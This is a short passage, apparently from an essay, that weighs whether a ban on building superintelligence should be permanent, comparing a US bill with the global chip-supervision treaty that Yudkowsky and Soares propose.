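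Supporters of a ban can reply that they want it to last. Congress can repeal a law, but creating a superintelligence may be irreversible, so it would be better to make the ban permanent by mistake than the superintelligence. The argument is strong if the ban can be reversed and nobody else builds superintelligence in the meantime. It fits the US bill better than the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because an authority that supervised the world's AI chips would have great power and its own reasons to continue. If AI methods improved despite the ban on research, the authority would also have to watch ever smaller collections of chips.
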